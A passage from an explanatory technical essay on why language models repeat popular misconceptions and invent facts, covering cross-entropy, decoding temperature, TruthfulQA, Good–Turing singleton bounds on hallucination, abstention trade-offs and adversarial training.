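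The proof depends only on how often people write each sentence, so truth affects the result only to the extent that the text is true. For example, bulls have trouble telling red from green and react to the cape's movement. But suppose that 70% of passages on the subject end with "colour" and 30% with "movement". If the model gives "colour" a probability $q$, its average loss on that word is $-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1 - q)$.

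| Probability of "colour" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 0.7, for the same reason that the best fit to Hanada's coin was its observed share of heads. A model that samples from this distribution repeats the misconception 70% of the time, but a model that is nearly always right about bulls has more than five times the loss.

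### Sampling and taking the likeliest word

Training fixes the probabilities, but the developer still has to decide how to turn them into text. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, gives "colour" 100% of the time. The temperature setting covers the range between greedy decoding and sampling words at their trained probabilities.

| Temperature | Error rate if 70% of passages are wrong | Error rate if 30% are wrong |
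|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature makes the majority's choice even more likely, whether or not it is right. Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps the most probable words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. A total of 0.9 keeps both endings, while 0.6 keeps only "colour".

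Greedy decoding could be right even though most passages are wrong, depending on how the passages are worded. If the 70% were split evenly among seven different wrong explanations, each would have a probability of 10%, and the one correct explanation, at 30%, would be the most likely single answer.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model can outperform the people it learned from. In their setting, the model that minimises loss is the average of those people, so its average score can't exceed that of the best person. At a low temperature, it acts more like a majority vote, which can beat every individual voter if they make different mistakes. To test this, the researchers trained chess models on human games from Lichess, capping the ratings of the players in each model's data. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up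 to 1300 both played at around 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

Beginners at chess blunder in many different ways, so their blunders tend to cancel out in a vote. A vote preserves a popular misconception because many people make the same mistake.

### Which writer the model imitates

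The 70% is an average over different kinds of writers. Suppose three-quarters of the passages about bulls come from forums, where 90% give the colour as the cause, and a quarter come from textbooks, where 10% do. The overall figure is 70%, but the model predicts each word from all the text before it. If that text makes the source certain, the loss-minimising model gives "colour" a probability of 90% on a forum and 10% in a textbook. With greedy decoding, it therefore always gets the answer wrong after forum text and right after textbook text.

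*The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers generally pretrain models on documents without any record of their source, so any distinctions a model learns to make between sources must come mainly from style. A carelessly typed question could therefore get the kind of answer that tends to follow such questions in the training data.

False statements earlier in a text can also make a model less accurate. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama-3-8B was less likely to complete a statement correctly when false sentences came before it. Yet a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy. The model evidently had information about which statements were true, but was less likely to use it after false sentences.

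### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of copied errors, predates ChatGPT. It contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions test for false answers that the training text makes likely, called imitative falsehoods. This excludes errors such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123, which is 152643. OpenAI's model gave that answer because it had learned multiplication badly, not because anyone's writing made 14812 likely.

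They first tried their questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed, and a separate score recorded whether the answer was informative. The models used greedy decoding.

| | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
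|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58% | 21% |

The human score comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. It shows what a careful person can do, but a perfect imitator of the general public would presumably score lower, since the questions were chosen because people tend to get them wrong.

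Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The smaller model's answer is true but uninformative. Larger models gave more informative answers, so some of the decline in truthfulness may come from giving more information. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where they couldn't give vague answers.

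Selecting questions against GPT-3 might also have exposed some quirk unrelated to imitation. Lin and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that this explains the trend. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although they had not selected questions against that family. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. These results fit the cross-entropy argument, which predicts that larger models will do better on facts that people get right and worse on facts that people get wrong.

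That trend describes the models of 2021, and Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning on other objectives to help more than increasing size alone. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 later reached 60% on a multiple-choice version with one correct option, but also that some of the reference answers are wrong or outdated. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

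TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores are easy to inflate. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% with the question hidden. Many of the wrong options were paraphrases of each other, so a test-taker could look for the odd one out. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that offers only two options. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that, in this version, a classifier using six features of style, such as length and hedging, still picked the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the pairs in which style most revealed the answer left 476 of 790 and brought the classifier close to chance, while the ranking of 14 models stayed largely the same.

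These shortcuts make a high multiple-choice score poor evidence that a model has stopped copying misconceptions. They don't undermine the original finding about size, which rests mainly on people grading full-sentence answers.

### Common falsehoods in newer models

Models released around 2025 rejected popular myths about psychology much more often than people did. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 statements, such as "We only use 10% of our brains", asking whether each was true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%, compared with 63% and 51% in the human results it used. Every statement was false, so a model inclined to answer "false" would score well without knowing any psychology.

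Context still affected the models' answers. They generally accepted more myths when the user began with "I truly believe". When the prompt included a passage arguing for the myth, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, but Llama 4 only 4%. Koopman and Zuccon also found that the models could write passages refuting the same myths. This is roughly what one would expect of a system that learned both sides of an argument from different writers.

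A study of autism came to the opposite conclusion. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, put 28 statements to 178 people in Spain and to versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025. They report an error rate of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. But their item-by-item results for people give an overall error rate of about 24%, since participants agreed with the average myth about 22% of the time and failed to agree with the average fact about 27% of the time. The researchers also converted people's answers to yes or no but recorded the models' answers as percentages of agreement, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Without item-by-item results for the models, it is hard to tell what the difference means.

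News stories are a harder case, because a false claim may spread before anyone has published a correction. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online, in some cases even after Full Fact had published a correction.

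Newer chatbots therefore still repeat well-known myths, but less often than people do, at least in psychology. We can't tell from these results whether pretraining is the reason, because all of these chatbots have also been through post-training and their developers may have filtered the text. Koopman and Zuccon suggest a simpler possibility, that the training text contains more refutations of these myths than endorsements.

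### Filtering and labelling the text

If the model reproduces the text, the obvious remedy is to change the text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The score compares the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. A model that only copies frequencies would score about 50%. The table gives results for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

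| Incorrect half of the training text | Share of probability on the correct solution |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| None, because all solutions were correct | 96.4–99.0% |

Models preferred random errors slightly less often than those errors appeared in the training data, but they usually learned a consistent false rule about as well as the true one. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, a smaller model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. A popular misconception is more like a consistent false rule than a random error, so, as Krestnikov notes, a filter that looks for unusual or contradictory text could miss it.

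Removing the errors worked very well here, but the experiment used a generator that could identify the wrong solutions, and a developer with trillions of words from the web has no equivalent. Checking text against reliable documents isn't always the best substitute. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways of filtering fine-tuning text, one using external documents and the other using the model's own estimates of which claims were true. Filtering by the model's estimates kept more claims that the documents didn't support, yet the resulting model wrote more accurately.

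A small amount of well-chosen text may be enough to change which writers a model imitates. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn to recognise groups of truthful and untruthful writers by their shared features. The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the others. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, even though learning a fact about one topic, such as that blood type doesn't affect personality, doesn't help answer a question about another, such as climate. Fine-tuning on false answers instead cut the figure to 10%.

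Some of that rise could come from learning TruthfulQA's style, since correct answers so often begin with "no". On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%. There is therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn a general habit of answering falsely than that it can learn one of answering truthfully.

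Labels let developers keep unreliable text in the training data while marking where it came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address in front of it, then leaving the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average performance of one trained the standard way while using 33% less data. Scrambled addresses also helped, which suggests that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Labels would help a model distinguish forum posts from textbooks, but someone still has to specify which it should imitate.

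### How far lower loss brings correct answers

Defenders of next-word prediction reply that predicting text well requires knowledge of the world. The most reliable way to predict what follows "1241 × 123 =" is to multiply. Understanding an experiment helps in predicting the last line of the laboratory report. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Zhicheng Lin, 2026) lists "next-token prediction" and "regression to the mean" among the popular ideas about these models that contain some truth but mislead.

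Much of the reply is right. In the TruthfulQA experiments, larger models did better on the ordinary trivia questions, and the chess models learned to play from move records without being told the rules. Lower loss should remove errors that people rarely write down, such as GPT-3's multiplication mistakes.

But a model that has learned a fact may not state it. To predict both the textbook and the forum, a model has to learn how bulls behave and also what people wrongly say about them. If training raises the probability it gives "colour" from 0.3 to 0.7, its loss falls from 0.95 to 0.61 nats while its error rate more than doubles. Lower loss brings more correct answers in contexts where most writers are right, and fewer where most are wrong.

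The reply is also little help in predicting how a model will behave once its loss has almost stopped changing. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo 3. In one test, the prompt labelled obvious claims as true or false, then asked about surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Across checkpoints, the model switched repeatedly between judging whether claims were true and judging whether they merely sounded true, while its loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks looked stable.

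Another test showed how sudden the switches could be. The prompt gave simple sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The 32-billion-parameter version got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. A single training step barely changed the results, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple ways of predicting text compete with more general ones for limited room in the model, and that the most recent data determines which the model uses.

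These prompts are deliberately misleading, and a model trained to continue documents could reasonably predict 4 after 1, 2 and 3. But the differences also showed up after further training. Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints, one that did well on their tests and one that did badly, and fine-tuned both on mathematics. The better one, saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of training, then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The other, saved after 4.9 trillion tokens, scored 29.8%.

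## How unknown facts are filled in with plausible ones

A language model trained on text with no errors would still state falsehoods, because no text covers everything. When the training text doesn't contain the answer to a question, a model trained to minimise cross-entropy answers the way people usually answer questions of that kind.

Suppose a model is trained on questions about people's birthdays, where 90% of the replies give the correct date, 10% are "I don't know", and none is wrong. Someone then asks it about a person who doesn't appear in the training text. Nothing in the text favors one date over another for this person, so the model gets the lowest average loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 10% and splitting the other 90% evenly among the 365 dates, at about 0.25% each. It therefore names a date 90% of the time, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so $0.9 \times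 364/365$, or 89.8%, of its replies are false.

The model learns to abstain as often as the writers did, whether or not it has learned the fact. If the training text gives Einstein's birthday hundreds of times, but 10% of the people asked for it say they don't know, the model will also answer "I don't know" 10% of the time, even though it has learned the date. Adding more abstentions to the text would reduce made-up birthdays for obscure people, but it would also reduce correct answers about Einstein unless the writers abstained mainly about obscure people. In real text, writers may even abstain less often about obscure people, because those who don't know a stranger's birthday rarely write that down, and whoever writes the stranger's obituary has looked it up.

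A judge who knows the person's birthday can tell the model from the writers about 95% of the time from a single reply, but a judge who doesn't know it can only guess, because the model's invented dates are spread across the year much as real birthdays are. If the model always admitted that it didn't know, the second judge would also be right 95% of the time, since the writers do so much less often.

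Chatbots make up plausible birthdays for real people. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

### From writing answers to marking them

The general theory compares producing a valid text with recognising one. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts, including "I don't know", and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. Assume that the training distribution $P$ never produces anything in $E$. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items come from $P$ and half are falsehoods picked evenly from $E$, and the task is to say which items are valid. Any generator $Q$ can take this quiz. It marks a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of falsehoods, and as false otherwise. Kalai and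 colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the total probability that the generator gives to falsehoods, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid?") is the share of quiz items it marks wrongly. The ratio of valid texts to false ones, $|V|/|E|$, is small when false texts far outnumber valid ones. The last term, $\delta = |Q(A) - P(A)|$, is the difference between the rate at which the generator produces texts above the cut-off (the set $A$) and their rate in the training distribution.

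The proof is short. The generator can make two kinds of mistake in the quiz:

- **It accepts a falsehood.** The quiz picks each falsehood with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the generator gives an accepted one more than $1/|E|$. Accepted falsehoods therefore add at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.
- **It rejects a valid text.** If a fraction $b$ of the training distribution lies below the cut-off, these rejections add $b/2$ to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. The generator must also put at least $b - \delta$ of its own probability below the cut-off. Valid texts there can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the rest has to go to falsehoods.

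Adding the two contributions gives the bound.

The unknown birthday has two valid replies (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones. The cut-off is 1/364, or 0.275%, and the model gives each date a probability of only 0.247%, so it rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up 45% of the quiz, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = 0.45$. The model abstains exactly as often as the writers, so $\delta = 0$. The bound is therefore $0.9 - 2/364$, or 89.5%, just below the actual error rate of 89.8%.

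This approach is useful because researchers have studied for decades why classifiers fail, and each reason for failing the quiz is also a reason for stating falsehoods. A model can fail because there is no pattern to learn, or because it is too crude to capture a pattern that exists. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "she" and "he" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

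### Why cross-entropy discourages extra caution

The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and minimising cross-entropy tends to make it small. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text in $A$ by a number $s$ and rescale so that everything still adds up to one. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

$$L(s) = -P(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 - Q(A) + s\,Q(A)\bigr)$$

The slope of the loss at $s = 1$, where nothing has changed yet, is $Q(A) - P(A)$, and $\delta$ is the size of this slope. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so training can still reduce it. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make such a change and that training gets close to a minimum.

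The table applies this to the unknown birthday, where 10% of the writers' replies are "I don't know" and the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the dates.

| Model says "I don't know" | False replies | Lower bound | $\delta$ | Average loss (nats) | Uninformed judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.8% | 89.5% | 0 | 5.63 | 50% |
| 50% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 0.4 | 6.00 | 70% |
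| 90% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 0.8 | 7.39 | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | none | 0.9 | infinite | 95% |

Every increase in caution lowers the number of false replies and raises the loss. In this example, $\delta$ is also the total variation distance that remains for a judge who doesn't know the birthday, so training removes exactly the difference that such a judge could detect.

"Calibration" has an unusual meaning here. The model in the bottom row is as badly calibrated as possible, as measured by $\delta$, because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than people do. But it does lack the facts, so it is also the only honest model in the table. Low $\delta$ doesn't require knowledge either. Kalai and colleagues note that a generator that gives every plausible text the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero.

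Direct evidence on calibration is limited. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But the theorem concerns the probability of a whole statement, which is quite different from confidence in the letters A to D.

### Facts that appear once

Predicting how often a model will invent birthdays requires knowing how often it will be asked about people who weren't in its training text. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which is now called the Good–Turing estimate. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. This is because an item removed from the sample will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once, so the share of items that would be new to the rest of the sample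 is exactly the share that appeared once.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first used this estimate to bound hallucination. They considered text generated without a prompt about facts such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch, where and why. They argue that if half of the posts about such facts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of what it writes on the subject. Their bound also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. This term is tiny for lunches, because the false possibilities are almost endless, but for birthdays it is 300/364, or 82%, which removes most of the bound.

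The 2025 version adds prompts and abstentions, and it works for birthdays. Let the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, be the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of false answers to question $c$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a text in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. A pretrained model should then hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This leaves out the small terms, which aren't always small. If $\delta$ is zero, the guaranteed rate is 19.3% with ten billion examples but only 7.7% with a million.

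The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose a text has 1,000 birthday mentions, 100 for each of eight celebrities and one for each of 200 other people. The singleton rate is 20%, although 96% of the people appear only once. A model could memorise the birthdays of all 200, so the predicted errors are about people missing from the text. The number of people mentioned once indicates how many are missing. The prediction assumes that users ask about people as often as the text mentions them. If they ask more often about obscure people, there will be more errors.

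The bound is nearly tight. The proof describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in the text and otherwise copies the writers' habits, as the model in the opening example did. For birthdays, its error rate is at most $\mathrm{sr} \times 364/365$, plus a sampling term that shrinks as the text grows. If nobody appears twice and 90% of the replies give a date, the first term is again 89.8%.

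Invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, but the singleton rate doesn't explain them. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, so few titles should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause could be poor representation, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. If so, a lookup table built from the training text alone could prevent many of these errors.

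### Facts that are partly predictable

The singleton theorem assumes that facts are arbitrary, meaning that each possible answer is equally likely to be right and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with another. Birthdays come close to this. At the other extreme, Kalai and Vempala give the example of 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning how to compare numbers, even if nobody ever wrote that inequality down. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on such facts.

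Many facts are partly predictable. A surname is a clue to someone's first language, and a chemist can often guess whether an untested compound will be stable. Such guesses are right far more often than the one in 365 expected when guessing a birthday, so the singleton rate may overestimate errors on these facts.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, extend the theory to facts like these. They point out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no room for discovery, because an unseen truth looks just like an unseen falsehood. They add a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability of being true, given the training data, of between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When a model generates statements from this frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations must satisfy

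$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{hallucinations}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per false claim. If the chances range from 20% to 60%, it makes between 0.25 and 1.5 discoveries per false claim.

In this theory, the share of facts seen only once in training limits discoveries as well as hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then counting exact matches with results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more facts seen only once consistently led to more discoveries, though the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated. A developer who removes these facts to reduce hallucination may therefore lose some correct guesses.

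### Testing the prediction on small models

Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk on the theory of Kalai and colleagues. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the earlier bound with data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. Monofacts are facts that appear once. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year.

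As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the predicted direction and is consistent with the bound, because miscalibration also rose. But a bigram model can invent a film by joining parts of two real ones, and models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less on the same kind of data. The 50% rate therefore depends on how crude the model is as well as on the share of monofacts.

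Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies. With fewer monofacts, the models learned faster and hallucinated less. The researchers also tried deliberately miscalibrating a model by repeating a few of its training examples, which the theory suggests could reduce hallucination. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed near its earlier level, but without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly.

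The repetition worked much less well in GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Late repetition increased its hallucinations, early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%, and doing both made little difference. The theory links hallucination to calibration, but developers evidently can't use it to predict which kind of miscalibration will help. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start bringing up the repeated facts everywhere.

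### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala say explicitly that their paper, despite its title, doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a system that uses a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, and it escapes the bound because its $\delta$ is large. OpenAI, summarizing that work, says hallucinations aren't inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The theorem is about pretrained models that copy how often people answer. Developers can train a model out of that habit afterwards, although grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages it to keep guessing.

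Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) took the opposite view in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, place that paper among proofs that no computable model can verify every truth or learn every true function. Such proofs can use diagonalisation, which means numbering all possible computable models and imagining a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question.

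The proof can't show that every model must state a falsehood, because a model that always says "I don't know" never does. It works only if abstaining counts as a failure, and then it shows that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues also accept. We also can't infer how often a model will be wrong in the real world from its being wrong about one question in an imagined one.

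Yona and colleagues object on more practical grounds that a model that abstains to avoid false answers may also have to withhold many right ones, because it can't distinguish them well enough. Good calibration doesn't solve this. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to identify which answers to withhold, like a forecaster who quotes the long-run average chance of rain every morning.

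In one simulation, a well-calibrated model was wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it had to discard 52% of its right ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a 71% chance of getting a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Published methods mostly reach between 70% and 85% on this measure for realistic factual questions. Even at 85%, the model would lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only at about 95%.

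The simulation shows the drawback of limited self-knowledge, but Yona and colleagues only conjecture that the limit is permanent. They also suggest that a model could give a doubtful answer and label it as doubtful, rather than abstain. A developer can eliminate hallucination, but with the confidence signals available so far, doing so would make a model much less useful.

### Breadth and validity

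A model can also avoid falsehoods by sticking to a narrow range of safe statements. Theorists have separately studied whether it can avoid them while still covering everything that is true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied a generator that sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language, which is one of an infinite list of candidates. The generator must eventually produce only new strings that belong to that language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved some algorithm can do this for any such list. However, the algorithm lost breadth as it ran, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether that loss was necessary.

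For example, suppose a language is either all the integers or all those from some unknown lowest number upwards. After many examples, the lowest number seen is −7. A cautious generator can safely produce any new number above −7, since every remaining candidate language includes it. But if the language has no lowest number, this generator will always miss infinitely many valid ones. A generator that tries −8 will cover more of the language if there is no lowest number, but will make an error if the lowest number is −7. More examples won't show which possibility is true, because any finite set of them fits both.

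Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most collections of candidate languages, a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, can't achieve both validity and breadth, however much text they see. But their definition of breadth is very demanding. The generator must eventually be able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen, so a chatbot that could never produce one particular true sentence would fail. A developer therefore can't use the result to work out how many falsehoods a usefully broad chatbot must produce.

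*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes both requirements by allowing a set rate of errors and partial breadth. For each combination of the two, it proves that some collection of languages permits that combination but nothing stricter. It is still an open question when a generator can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

The conflict disappears if the generator is also given examples of what is invalid. In the whole-number example, it could start from the hypothesis that there is no lowest number. If the lowest is in fact −7, the examples will eventually include −8 marked as invalid, and the generator can correct itself. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, with negative examples, a generator can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list of languages. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could supply these examples. Ordinary training text can't,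 because it contains what people wrote without marking the plausible alternatives as false.

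## Training against a discriminator

Ordinary text doesn't come with negative examples, but a generator's output can supply them. In adversarial training, a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell real samples from generated ones, while the generator learns to fool it. Generated samples serve as negative examples even when they are correct. Pretraining approaches the indistinguishability target indirectly, through cross-entropy, while the adversarial loss directly measures how well the discriminator can tell the two kinds of sample apart.

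### How the two models train

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared the two models to counterfeiters and police. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. Training alternates between two steps:

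1. Take a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, and adjust the discriminator to raise its estimates for the real samples and lower them for the generated ones.
2. Generate a new batch, keep the discriminator fixed, and adjust the generator so that the discriminator's estimates for its samples go up.

The discriminator pushes the following quantity up, and the generator pushes it down:

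$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

Each output $x$ contributes $P(x)\log D(x) + Q(x)\log(1 - D(x))$. This is largest where its slope, $P(x)/D(x) - Q(x)/(1 - D(x))$, is zero, so the optimal discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{P(x)}{P(x) + Q(x)}$$

For example, when the computer always gives pi as 3.14, the optimal discriminator assigns that answer a 35% chance (0.55/1.55) of coming from Turing's analyser, and any other answer a 100% chance.

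Putting $D^*$ back into the formula leaves the generator with the loss $2\,\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) - \log 4$, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only when $Q = P$, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, when no output can come from both distributions. In *How to Train your Generative Models?*, Huszár explains it with a coin toss that decides whether a judge sees a real or a generated sample. The divergence is the average information the sample gives about the result of the toss. Total variation determines how often the best judge guesses that result correctly, so the two measures are related but can rank generators differently.

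In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues had to change the generator's loss because the discriminator detects fakes easily early in training, which leaves $\log(1 - D)$ almost flat. They suggest having the generator maximise $\log D$ instead. If the discriminator gives a fake a 0.1% chance of being real, this change makes the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before conversion to a probability, 999 times as steep.

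They also warn of "the Helvetica scenario", now usually called mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different random inputs into the same output. This can happen if the generator trains too long without enough updates to the discriminator. Their proof that training reaches $Q = P$ assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training adjusts the distribution $Q$ directly. Real training adjusts the parameters of neural networks, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold in that case.

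### Covering every mode or settling on a few

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argued that likelihood is the wrong objective for a model whose samples should pass a Turing test. He assumes that a sample looks worse to a human judge the more it surprises them, with surprise measured by the negative log of the probability the judge would have given it. He also assumes that the judge has learned the true distribution $P$. The generator should then make $-\log P(x)$ small on average over its own samples. A generator could do this by always giving the single most likely output, so he adds a term that rewards variety, and the sum is

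$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

This is the KL divergence from the model to the data, whereas maximum likelihood minimises the divergence from the data to the model. Both are zero when $Q = P$, so the choice matters only when the model can't match the data exactly.

Suppose the staff of a bilingual office open their messages with "Guten Morgen" or "Buenos días" equally often and mix the two languages in 1% of messages. A very simple model that chooses the second word independently of the first can't match the staff, so what it learns depends on the objective.

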